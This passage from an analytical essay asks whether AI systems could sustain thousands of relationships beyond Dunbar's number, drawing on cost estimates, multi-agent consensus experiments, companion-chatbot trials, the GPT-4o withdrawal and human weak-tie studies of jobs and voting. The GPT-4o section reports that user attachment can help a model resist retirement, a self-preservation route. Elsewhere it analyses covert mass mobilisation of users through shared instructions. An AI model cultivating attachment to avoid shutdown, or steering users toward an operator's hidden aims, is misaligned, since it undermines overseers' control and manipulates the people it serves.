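| 3,000 tokens written per exchange, including reasoning before the reply | $9,200 | $0.92 |
| 200 exchanges a week per person | $38,000 | $3.80 |
| Prices ten times as high | $38,000 | $3.80 |
| 150,000 tokens read per exchange | $60,600 | $6.06 |
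| 1 million people | $380,000 | $0.38 |

The longest histories in Chao and colleagues' test were about 150,000 tokens. A system that read that much before every reply would cost about $9 for each hour of staff time, 16 times as much as one that read a short selection. At that price, it would lose much of its advantage over human staff in low-wage countries. Operators therefore have a strong reason to give the model only a few selected facts, even though selection causes many of the errors in the memory tests.

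The calculation leaves out storage, engineers' salaries and the cost of attracting 10,000 people. Having the model extract facts after each exchange could roughly double the bill if it reread the same 8,000 tokens. Even with several such additions, the total would be far below the cost of 167 employees.

Few instances would be busy at any moment. A model can reply faster than an employee, who has to read, think and type. If it takes ten seconds per reply, 200,000 replies take about 556 hours. Four instances running around the clock could produce them in a week, or 20 if everyone wrote during the same four hours each evening. Searching the records would add almost no time. Deng and Sinchaisri's program typically found its facts in a quarter of a millisecond, and most of the delay came from the model reading them.

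Users may not have time for such frequent exchanges. If each exchange also takes the user two minutes, each person spends 40 minutes a week on the AI. By Dunbar's percentages, that is more than someone with 20 hours a week for socializing gives to any one person outside their closest five. The AI could settle for weaker ties, since a single exchange costs about two cents and a yearly message to 10,000 people would cost $190.

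### Whether many instances are one party

Suppose all 10,000 people use the same company's assistant, and the company wants them to come to a public meeting on Saturday. Tom may have talked to one instance on Monday and another on Thursday, and neither is in contact with the instances that talk to his sister. Whether all these ties belong to one party depends on what the instances share.

Instances that share weights have the same abilities and much the same manner, but without Tom's record, Thursday's instance would have no information about his conversation on Monday. The company could even do without shared weights and serve half its users with a different model.

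Thursday's instance needs Tom's record, because without it he has no continuing relationship with anything, but it doesn't need the records of the other 9,999 people. Pooled records would help the company organize a crowd, since it could offer lifts to people who live near each other or tell Tom that his sister is coming. But the company can ask everyone to come without pooling their records.

Instances need shared aims, because if one encourages people to attend a meeting and another tells them to stay at home, the company can't use all the relationships for one purpose. The simplest way to give instances a common aim is to put the same instruction in every context window. An instance can then mention the meeting to someone at a suitable point in the conversation, using the interests listed in that person's record, without needing information about anyone else.

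So the company needs a separate record for each person and a common instruction, but it doesn't need shared weights or a pooled memory. Deployed products normally keep users' memories separate, which protects Tom's privacy, but the company can still use every relationship for the same purpose.

Burgess's Promise Theory, described in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), deals with cooperation between agents, human or machine, that nobody fully controls from outside. Its basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." By this rule, Monday's instance can't promise Tom that Thursday's instance will help him look for a flat. Thursday's instance would have to take on the promise itself. To do that, it would need a record of the promise and an aim that includes keeping it.

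Burgess also allows agents to contain other agents, so the company and its instances could count as one large agent that makes its own promises. This description seems more natural when the company controls both the records and the instructions, and it would make the company the other party to all 10,000 relationships. The company could also change the assistant's aims overnight without telling Tom.

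In Burgess's theory, an offer has no effect unless the receiver accepts it. Likewise, instances can reliably pass on a request, but each of the 10,000 users still decides whether to spend Saturday at a meeting.

### Whether instances can agree among themselves

Without an instruction from an operator, the instances would have to settle on an aim themselves. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied a very simple version of this problem in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025, first released in 2024). They gave one opinion to half of a group of agents and another to the rest, with all the agents running on the same model. The opinions were just letters, so there was no reason to prefer either. They then picked agents at random, one at a time, showed each a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory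 of earlier turns.

Most models tended to follow the majority. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. In a group of 50 that is split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. An agent then joins the larger side with a probability of 50% if β is 0, 60% if β is 1, and 77% if β is 3.

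If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. For the whole group to agree within a reasonable time, β has to be above roughly ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents. That threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so beyond a critical size full agreement was practically impossible. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

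De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, which they put at about 200, and conclude that some models can coordinate in larger groups than people can without rules and institutions. But their experiment measures agreement among agents that all see the same list of opinions. The agents have no history with each other or obligations to each other, so they have no relationships in Dunbar's sense. A person could also count the opinions on a list of 1,000 strangers and join the majority without knowing any of them. The human figure comes from Dunbar's work on primates, not from people doing the same task.

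The models in that study all date from mid-2024 or earlier. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, measured how newer ones respond to such lists and calculated how groups of them would behave. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 correctly identified even a small majority at every size tested, so Itkin found no critical size for them. Itkin calculated a critical size of about 900 for GPT-4o, but this limit disappeared when the prompt gave the number of agents on each side. Itkin attributes the limit to difficulty reading a long list. But GPT-4o had no such difficulty when asked only which opinion was more common, so the limit may come from having to count and choose at the same time.

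Itkin's sizes aren't comparable with the earlier ones because he sets the threshold at β = 1, which is enough for a lasting majority but not for full agreement. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9, so it has no critical size by Itkin's criterion but would have a limit of about 45 agents by De Marzo and colleagues' criterion. The equation for P(m) suggests that a large group with that β would settle with about 97% of its agents on one side. A majority that large is enough for collective action, so unanimity is an unnecessarily strict test of whether instances can act together.

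Group size has a different effect when agents can't see the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents meet in random pairs and choose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt described its last five meetings, which allows only 1,365 possible histories. Flint and colleagues therefore recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every history, and used those probabilities to simulate very large groups.

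Small groups could settle on either word, depending on chance events early in the game. Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large groups of Llama agents never agreed. Groups sometimes chose a word that their members had not initially preferred. With one pair of words, single copies of Llama 3.1 favoured one, but groups of six or more favoured the other. Testing one instance may therefore not show what thousands of interacting copies would settle on.

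Letting agents talk to each other doesn't necessarily help them reach consensus. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) had agents in a network choose between red and blue, and measured the largest connected group of one colour. For most of the open models (those whose weights anyone can download), this group was smaller when neighbours could exchange messages. Most of these models then did no better than agents that chose at random, and some did worse.

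These experiments involve arbitrary choices with only game points at stake, so they are weak evidence of whether instances would agree on something as consequential as a political aim. They show that identical weights don't guarantee that instances will act together. An operator's instruction is a much simpler way to coordinate them.

### An avatar that socializes for someone

An AI system could also help one person keep up more human relationships. Raptis, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Sparing User Time with a Socially-Aware Independent Metaverse Avatar*, modelled an AI avatar that meets friends in a virtual world on its owner's behalf and then briefs the owner. They assume the briefing is necessary because a friendship that takes none of the owner's attention would fade into acquaintance.

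Suppose Maria sends an avatar to see Tom. Raptis and colleagues assume that it has to spend 1.29 times as long with him as Maria would have spent to have the same effect. They base this on an experiment in which people rated their sense of another's presence at 4.182 out of 5 with a human and 3.236 with a computer. The briefing takes 0.63 of the avatar's time with Tom, a value based on how far researchers can compress text and how expressive people find chatbots. For every hour that Maria hands over, then, the avatar spends 77 minutes with Tom and Maria spends 49 minutes hearing about it:

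time saved = 60 − (60 × 1.29 × 0.63) = 11 minutes

Raptis and colleagues also limit briefings to 50 minutes a day, or 304 hours a year, because people's attention runs out. With that limit, Maria could hand over about 374 hours of socializing a year and save 70 hours after subtracting the briefings. The model gives each person in the outermost layer 8.8 hours a year, so she would have time for about eight more relationships.

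Raptis and colleagues mention a much larger increase, in which a user with about 1,000 spare hours might double the outermost layer and go well beyond Dunbar's number. Their example is someone who spends 1,288 hours a year with 117 people. Even if briefings took no time, this person would have to hand over 78% of those hours to free 1,000. If the avatar took over every meeting, the user would never see their friends, and briefings could still last no more than about 10 minutes per hour of conversation, compared with the 38 that Raptis and colleagues consider realistic.

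The avatar did better at scheduling. Raptis and colleagues simulated a year of meetings for people with 68, 126 or 170 relationships. Each meeting had a deadline, and the user couldn't see certain pairs of friends on the same day. The avatar reduced the total penalty for late meetings by about 95% when there were few such conflicts and 75% when there were many. Most of the benefit disappeared as the time spent on briefings approached 80% of the avatar's time, because above about 78% users would save time by seeing their friends themselves.

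No real users or friends took part, and the figure of 1.29 is especially doubtful because a 29% higher rating doesn't mean that 29% more time would make up the difference. Tom might enjoy 77 minutes with the avatar and still feel that Maria hadn't come to see him.

Better summaries could shorten the briefings, but Maria would then know less about each friend. She had the same problem with human deputies, and it would get worse if the avatar took on thousands of people. With 304 hours a year for briefings and 10,000 supporters, she could spend less than two minutes a year hearing about each one. An AI system could avoid this problem only by keeping up the relationships for itself rather than for Maria, since it would then have nobody to brief.

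## How people relate to the AI systems already in use

More than a billion people now talk to an AI assistant every week, so researchers can observe some of what was calculated in the last section. Most people treat the assistant as a tool, but a minority become attached to it. In August 2025, users protested the loss of one model so strongly that the company brought it back.

### How many people use AI for company

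OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026. These figures appear in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, which also reports more than 100 million paying users. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, gives a billion users for Google's Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta AI. Those counts are monthly, so they include people who open the app only once a month and aren't comparable with OpenAI's weekly figures.

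Figures for companion apps vary because they measure different things. *Cuddling up to the computer*, an article in the Otago Daily Times, reports that Replika, an app in which people create a character to confide in or flirt with, has more than 40 million users. The radio programme Science Friday reports roughly half a billion downloads of companion chatbots, while The New World, a British newspaper, reports that 200 million or more people use them. Downloads include those by people who delete the app after ten minutes, so the number of people with a lasting tie to a chatbot is probably far below half a billion.

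Surveys measure more directly what people use AI for. Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), a podcast transcript, cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40% of those under 50, turned to chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), a team based partly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used dedicated companions.

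If 4% of ChatGPT's weekly users also talked to it every day for company, that would be 48 million people. British adults aren't typical of the world's users, and the true share could be much lower. But even a hundredth of that number would be 480,000 people, or 3,200 times Dunbar's number.

### When use becomes a relationship

A relationship in Dunbar's sense requires obligation and trust on both sides, so daily conversation alone isn't enough. Arnet (2025) notes in *Can an AI Be Your Friend?* that many teenagers report social interactions with AI companions but only 9% explicitly consider them friends. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that today's chatbots can't care about anyone and so can't be ideal friends. She adds that plenty of human friendships also fall short of the ideal but are still useful or enjoyable.

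Some people become attached to an AI without meaning to. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old American who began using AI in 2023 for tasks such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a customised version of the assistant Claude, which she calls Teddy. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. One case can't show how often this happens, but counting only the users of companion apps would miss some of the strongest attachments.

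### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

Surveys can't separate the effects of AI from the reasons people turn to it. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI therefore ran a randomized trial with 981 adults, most of whom had never used a companion chatbot (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

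In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day talking to the chatbot, barely more than the required minimum. They received $100 for completing the study, so their persistence is weak evidence of how much they wanted the conversations. Those using the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those using text. Emotional dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

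At the end of a month-long study of ChatGPT users by Fang and colleagues, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who talked less, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start.

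That last result doesn't show that talking to ChatGPT more made people lonelier, because the researchers randomized the voice and topic of the conversations but not their length. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study doesn't rule this out.

### What a warmer manner does

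Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on attachment, because they varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. At a setting of +1, the model joked and talked about feelings and its supposed life. At −1, it was cold and formal. They assigned each of 2,028 participants to one of five settings and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

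At first, people found the warm versions (those with a positive setting) 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was only 4 points. Over the month, people became more attached to the AI but found it less rewarding. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which was greater with the warm versions, rose by about two points a week, while their sense that the AI understood them fell by nearly as much.

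At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, which took a little extra time. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned participants to the two studies. Politeness probably explains some of the goodbyes, but those who said goodbye also reported much more sadness about the conversations ending, averaging 66 points compared with 36 for the others.

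Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more over time but liked it less. That figure is hard to interpret, because about a quarter would have shown the same combination if their ratings had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. About one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a distant one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

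Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about +0.3. Companies may therefore have unintentionally come close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment, since people who compare replies in a single session prefer a moderately warm one.

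None of this improved participants' wellbeing. After a month, emotional health was the same with the warm and distant versions, and any difference in loneliness or social connection was too small to detect. The study used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, so a more capable one might do better or create stronger attachments.

### What being remembered adds

The same experiment tested persistent memory. For half the participants, a second model summarized each conversation, and the researchers put the summaries in the context window for later conversations. For the other half, every conversation started from scratch. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, participants whose AI had memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others.

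Yet memory changed their feelings much less than the AI's manner did:

| Outcome, in points out of 100 | Warm instead of distant manner | Memory instead of none | Emotional instead of political topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 | +5.7 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 | +5.4 |

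Even with these shifts, the average participant placed the AI closer to a tool than to a friend. That judgement formed within a week and then stayed about the same.

Warmth also made people feel that the AI knew them. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for personalization. An operator might therefore get much of the benefit of remembering people without the cost and errors of storing facts about them.

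Four weeks is a short time to test this, though. Participants picked each day's subject from a menu of 25, so a conversation rarely depended on the one before, and there was little shared history to forget. If Maria, Tom's friend of ten years, forgot the divorce he told her about last month and asked how his wife was, he would mind a great deal. Memory may matter more for keeping an old relationship than for starting a new one.

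### The human side of the limit

The main objection to the claim that AI can exceed Dunbar's limit is that relationships have two sides, and the human side is as constrained as before. An AI can hold 10,000 conversations at once, but each one still takes up a person's time.

Suppose that 10,000 people each have 20 hours a week for socializing, and give 40% of it to their closest five. One place among the five takes

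(20 × 0.4) / 5 = 1.6 hours a week

so an AI that held such a place with everyone would need 16,000 hours of other people's time each week. About 95 instances running around the clock could supply the AI's half of the conversations. The human half is equal to the entire social time of 800 people. Places further out cost much less:

| Place in each person's network | Time per person per week | Total for 10,000 people |
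|---|---|---|
| One of the closest 5 | 96 minutes | 16,000 hours |
| One of the next 10 | 24 minutes | 4,000 hours |
| One of the remaining 135 | About 3.6 minutes | About 600 hours |

The human limit restricts how much of any one person's life the AI can occupy, but not how many people it can reach. Maria can have only 12 close friends because they all share her 20 hours. The AI's ties draw on the separate time of 10,000 people, and each new user adds more. The limit also restricts how many AI systems can be close to the same person, since five would fill every place that person has for close relationships.

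Some of those places may be empty. Brookings reports that the share of American adults without a single close friend rose from 3% in 1990 to 12% in 2021. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta runs a rival assistant, has claimed that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. In remarks that FlowingData (2025) quotes, he attributed the upper limit to being "too busy" and said AI would probably not replace in-person contact. He has a commercial interest in the idea, but an AI could fill an empty place without displacing anyone.

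The time could also come from outside the 20 hours. Users of the companion app Character.AI spent an average of 93 minutes a day with its chatbots in 2024, according to Brookings. That is nearly 11 hours a week, more than the eight hours our example allows for all five closest people. Derek, whom the sociologist James Muldoon interviewed for the book *Love Machines*, talked to his AI companion for 12 hours a day after a break-up during the pandemic. That is 84 hours a week, far more than the 20-hour budget, so most of it must have replaced sleep, work, television or empty time. Some Character.AI users may likewise be giving up games or videos rather than time with friends.

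An AI tie may also need less time. A chatbot replies at once, and nobody has to travel or find a free afternoon to see it. Participants spent about 37 minutes a week with ChatGPT in Fang and colleagues' trial, and between 25 and 50 minutes a week with the model in Kirk and colleagues' trial. At 37 minutes each, 10,000 ties would take about 6,200 hours a week instead of 16,000. However, most people in these trials formed only mild attachments, so the results don't show that 37 minutes a week is enough for a close tie.

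An AI companion may also need less attention than a friend. Maria has to keep up with Tom's life and sometimes put up with his moods, whereas Derek said of his companion that "we never quarrel". The most attached users may lose this advantage over time. Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika in which emotionally dependent users often saw the chatbot as having needs and feelings that they had to look after, so they took on some of the work of a human friendship even though the chatbot didn't need it.

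Finally, the AI could be a contact in the outer layers, where people would hardly notice the time it took. But people give these contacts so little time because they care less about them.

### Whether AI takes time from other people

If people's social time is fixed, a close tie to an AI should weaken their other ties, as new friends seemed to do for the school-leavers Roberts and Dunbar studied. A researcher on artificial intimacy, writing in Quillette (2024), worries that virtual friends could monopolise time and "headspace" that family and close friends need. Several studies have found the pattern this would produce, but they can't establish its cause.

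*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who already used companion chatbots, found that heavier users had smaller social networks. The study notes that the chatbot might have reduced their contact with people, or that people with few contacts might have turned to the chatbot. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a paper by Yutong Zhang of Stanford and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 found the lowest wellbeing among users who confided most in AI companions, especially those with few people to talk to. SmarterArticles takes this to mean that confiding in a chatbot does harm, but unhappy people with nobody else to tell have more reason to confide in one, which would produce the same result.

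Other research finds that companions help. 24.kg's *Ученые доказали способность ИИ-компаньонов снижать чувство одиночества* summarizes five studies with 1,447 people in Britain and the United States, in which AI companions reduced loneliness when users felt heard. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, but described the relief as temporary. These results are compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding of no benefit after a month, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without changing the rest of their life.

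The randomized trials can't settle whether AI displaces human contact, partly because everyone in their main comparisons talked to an AI, and partly because they talked to it so briefly. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the study's heaviest user spent only 28. Character.AI's average user spent over 17 times as long with chatbots as the average participant did, or about an hour and a half a day. People can easily take five minutes from scrolling through their phones, but it's much harder to find an hour and a half without seeing someone less. People who talk to an AI that much would also have the closest ties to it.

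### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The clearest case of people acting on such ties began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Some users reacted as if they had lost someone. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a study of comments in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and described the old model as "like a friend of my heart". Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced early that year that developers' access to the model would end in February.

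Attachment was only one reason for the protest over GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of personal attachment in 402, or 27%. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without notice, or objected that paying customers should be able to choose their model. Some posts showed more than one of these motives, and some users might have found it easier to complain about lost work than to admit they missed a chatbot.

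The campaign went beyond complaints. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 11% concerned collective action, and another 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users shortly before the switch, so even if a different person wrote each post, fewer than one user in 10,000 was represented. The collection presumably missed many protesters, but a very small share of users was evidently enough to make a company respond.

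It is less clear how much the protest hurt OpenAI. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT's growth slowed in the autumn of 2025, after the backlash and as competition grew. Weekly users still increased by about 100 million between July and October.

The protesters fit the definition of a coalition fairly well, since they acted together for a shared end and spent time and effort on it. No operator had instructed GPT-4o to recruit them, and the company that controlled it was their opponent. Some of them acted because of their ties to the model. The hashtag let them find one another and see how many others were angry, which people who each talk only to an AI can't do. These ties between users made it possible to act together.

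When OpenAI changed the model, users kept their accounts, but some felt that their companion had gone. For them, the relationship was with a particular way of talking, which fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that manner mattered more than memory. A company that wants to use thousands of such relationships for its own purposes may therefore be less free to replace its model than the last section suggested.

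The users who protested were defending something they enjoyed or relied on, and each of them stood to get it back. Their protest does not show that they would have supported whatever cause GPT-4o promoted, and it is weak evidence of how many would have given up a Saturday for a public meeting if asked.

However, this kind of support could be enough for an AI system to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The model wouldn't need to ask for help or even have a preference about being retired. Users' support brought GPT-4o back for a time, but OpenAI still decided when to withdraw it.

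## Experiments on weak ties and brief contact between people

The people who protested for GPT-4o were unusually attached to it. Most of the thousands of ties an AI system might maintain would be much weaker, so its power would depend largely on what weak ties can do. Social scientists have studied weak ties between people for more than 50 years, and Facebook and LinkedIn have run experiments on millions of people.

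### Why acquaintances bring news

The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the classic argument for the value of acquaintances in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). He measured the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of their relationship, how much they confide in each other, and the favours they exchange. If Maria is close to both Tom and Ana, the two will probably meet, because both spend a lot of time with her, and get on, because close friends tend to be alike. Close friends therefore form circles in which everyone hears much the same news.

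A bridge, a tie that provides the only path between two circles, is almost always weak. If Maria had a close friend in another circle, her other close friends would get to know that person too, which would create a second path. News from outside the circle therefore tends to arrive through acquaintances. Granovetter cites a study of 851 pupils at a Michigan junior high school, who each listed their eight best friends in order. The researchers started from a few pupils and traced their choices outward. They reached the fewest people by following only first and second choices, and the most by following seventh and eighth choices.

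Granovetter also interviewed people in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found their job through a contact, 17% saw that person at least twice a week, 56% less than twice a week but more than once a year, and 28% once a year or less. Donald Light suggested to him that this might only reflect how many weak ties people have. Dunbar's figures support that objection. People see only about five others every week, or 3% of a network of 150, so each of those five was nearly six times as likely to lead to a job as each of the rest. But the closest five take up 40% of a person's social effort and supplied only 17% of the jobs, so weak ties led to more jobs relative to the effort they took. The comparison is rough, because people also see colleagues every week without being close to them.

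For someone with little time, the benefit per hour matters, which favours weak ties. An AI system has plenty of time, so the benefit from each tie matters more, and strong ties seem to provide more of it.

Even in job-hunting, people needed more than information. In 39% of cases, job-changers heard about the job directly from an employer they already knew, and in another 45% they heard through one intermediary. The few who heard through longer chains were much less likely to have a contact who recommended them.

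### LinkedIn's experiments

Granovetter's interviews couldn't show whether weak ties caused people to get jobs. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the new connections it suggested to more than 20 million members. Some versions of its algorithm led members to form more ties with people with whom they had few mutual connections, and other versions led them to form fewer. Members made about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs during the experiments.

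The researchers counted a job as coming through a tie if someone joined a company where their contact had already been working for at least a year, and the two had connected at least a year before the move. Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that the contact mentioned a vacancy or recommended the person for the job.

In the raw data, strong ties seemed more useful than weak ones, as they had in earlier studies of Facebook. But people's careers also affect whom they connect with. When the researchers used only the differences produced by the random changes, weak ties were more useful. Contacts who shared more connections with a person were more likely to lead to a job, up to about ten shared connections, after which each extra one reduced the chance. A contact with no shared connections may know little that is relevant, while one with dozens probably hears the same news as everyone else.

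When the researchers measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. But all of these ties were new and began with a click on a suggestion, so even the strongest were unlike a ten-year friendship. Weak ties increased job applications more than strong ties did in industries that rely heavily on software, while strong ties increased them more in other industries.

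### Getting people to vote

Voting takes more effort than hearing about a job, and public records show who voted. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a message that Facebook showed to nearly all its adult American users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. The message encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, counted how many other users had voted, and offered an "I Voted" button. About 60 million people saw a version that also displayed up to six of their friends who had clicked the button. About 611,000 people saw the message without any friends, and 613,000 saw no message.

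Showing friends' faces increased the share of people who clicked the button from 17.96% to 20.04%. To measure actual voting, Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw friends' faces than among those who saw no message. Without the faces, the message had an estimated effect of 0.00 points, with a margin of error of about 0.55 points either way. Both versions told people how many strangers had voted, so the comparison suggests that only the example of friends made a difference, although the version without faces could have had a small effect too.

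The message also affected people whose friends had seen it. Users had an average of 149 Facebook friends. Bond and colleagues counted about ten of these as close because they and the user interacted often on the site.

| Effect of friends having seen the message | About 10 close friends | About 139 other friends |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of clicking "I Voted", per friend | 0.099 points | 0.011 points |
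| Added clicks in total | 559,000 | 886,000 |
| Added chance of voting, per friend | 0.224 points | No detectable effect |
| Added votes in total | 282,000 | None detected |

Each weak tie had a ninth of the effect of a close tie on clicks, but people had so many weak ties that together these produced more clicks. Even in such numbers, weak ties made no difference to voting. Close friends accounted for 282,000 extra votes, compared with about 60,000 from the message's direct effect on the people who saw it.

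The total for close friends is uncertain. Almost everyone saw the message, so the experiment mostly compared people whose close friends had all seen it with people who had one close friend who hadn't. Multiplying that difference by ten assumes that every close friend adds the same amount. Bond and colleagues also call their cut-off for close friends arbitrary, and it includes exactly the two deciles of friendships in which the effect on voting was statistically significant.

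Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues analysed the results in *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), using 15 million matched records. They found a direct effect of 0.24 points after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, but could not distinguish the effect from chance without that adjustment. Each close friend who saw the banner at the top of the page added about 0.10 points. Stories about friends' voting, shown further down the page, had no measurable effect beyond the people who saw them. Jones and colleagues estimate that the experiment produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. The effects were smaller than in 2010, but close friends again accounted for most of the added votes.

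Strangers can get people to vote if they ask in person. Bond and colleagues note that most ways of contacting voters have little or no effect, and that face-to-face appeals work best while e-mails seem not to work. They also cite an experiment in which a stranger canvassed one person in a two-person household, and the other, who heard about the visit at home, became more likely to vote.

### Changing how people vote

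Campaigns also try to persuade people to switch candidates, which is harder than getting them to the polls. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier American field experiments with nine new ones. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election added an average of 0.13 percentage points to a candidate's vote (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800. The new experiments tested doorstep conversations, and nearly all of them also found no effect.

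The canvassers in these experiments already personalized what they said by asking each voter which issue was most urgent, then explaining the candidates' records on it. Kalla and Broockman think this fails because voters can rely on party labels and have already heard what they care to know. In votes on ballot measures, which have no party labels, contact added 3.2 points. Contact many months before a general election often seemed to work at first, but the effect disappeared by election day.

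In two experiments, candidates who knocked on doors themselves gained far more, about 21 points in a general election and 42 in a primary. If those estimates are right, Maria would do much better to visit voters herself than to send Tom, though she can visit only a limited number. But the intervals run from near zero to 41 points for the general election and from 5 to 80 for the primary, so the true effects could be much smaller.

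### When one conversation works

Some conversations with strangers have lasting effects. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019), 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. The canvassers asked for each voter's opinion and listened without judging. Then they told a story about someone affected and asked the voter for a relevant experience of their own. Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist persuasion partly because changing their minds means admitting a mistake, and that a story from someone who doesn't condemn them is less threatening than an argument.

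One of their experiments compared this approach with otherwise identical conversations that used only arguments. The arguments had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories reduced prejudice and opposition to immigrant-friendly policies by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, so most people's opinions changed little if at all. Similar conversations about transgender people had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations in a second experiment and 0.04 in a third, which used phone calls.

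In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested parts of the approach separately and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. The experiences didn't have to be the canvasser's own, since a video of somebody else's story also worked. The canvasser and the voter didn't need a relationship either, and what the canvasser did in one conversation mattered more than whether they ever spoke again. But these experiments used surveys to measure opinions, and a slight increase in a voter's tolerance doesn't mean that the voter has joined a group.

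### Acting at a risk

Voting and answering surveys take little effort and carry little risk, but a coalition may need its members to take risks. Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to dangerous activism, so the evidence on it comes from history. In the summer of 1964, hundreds of volunteers, mostly white students from the North, went to Mississippi for the Freedom Summer campaign to register Black voters. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers as the project began.

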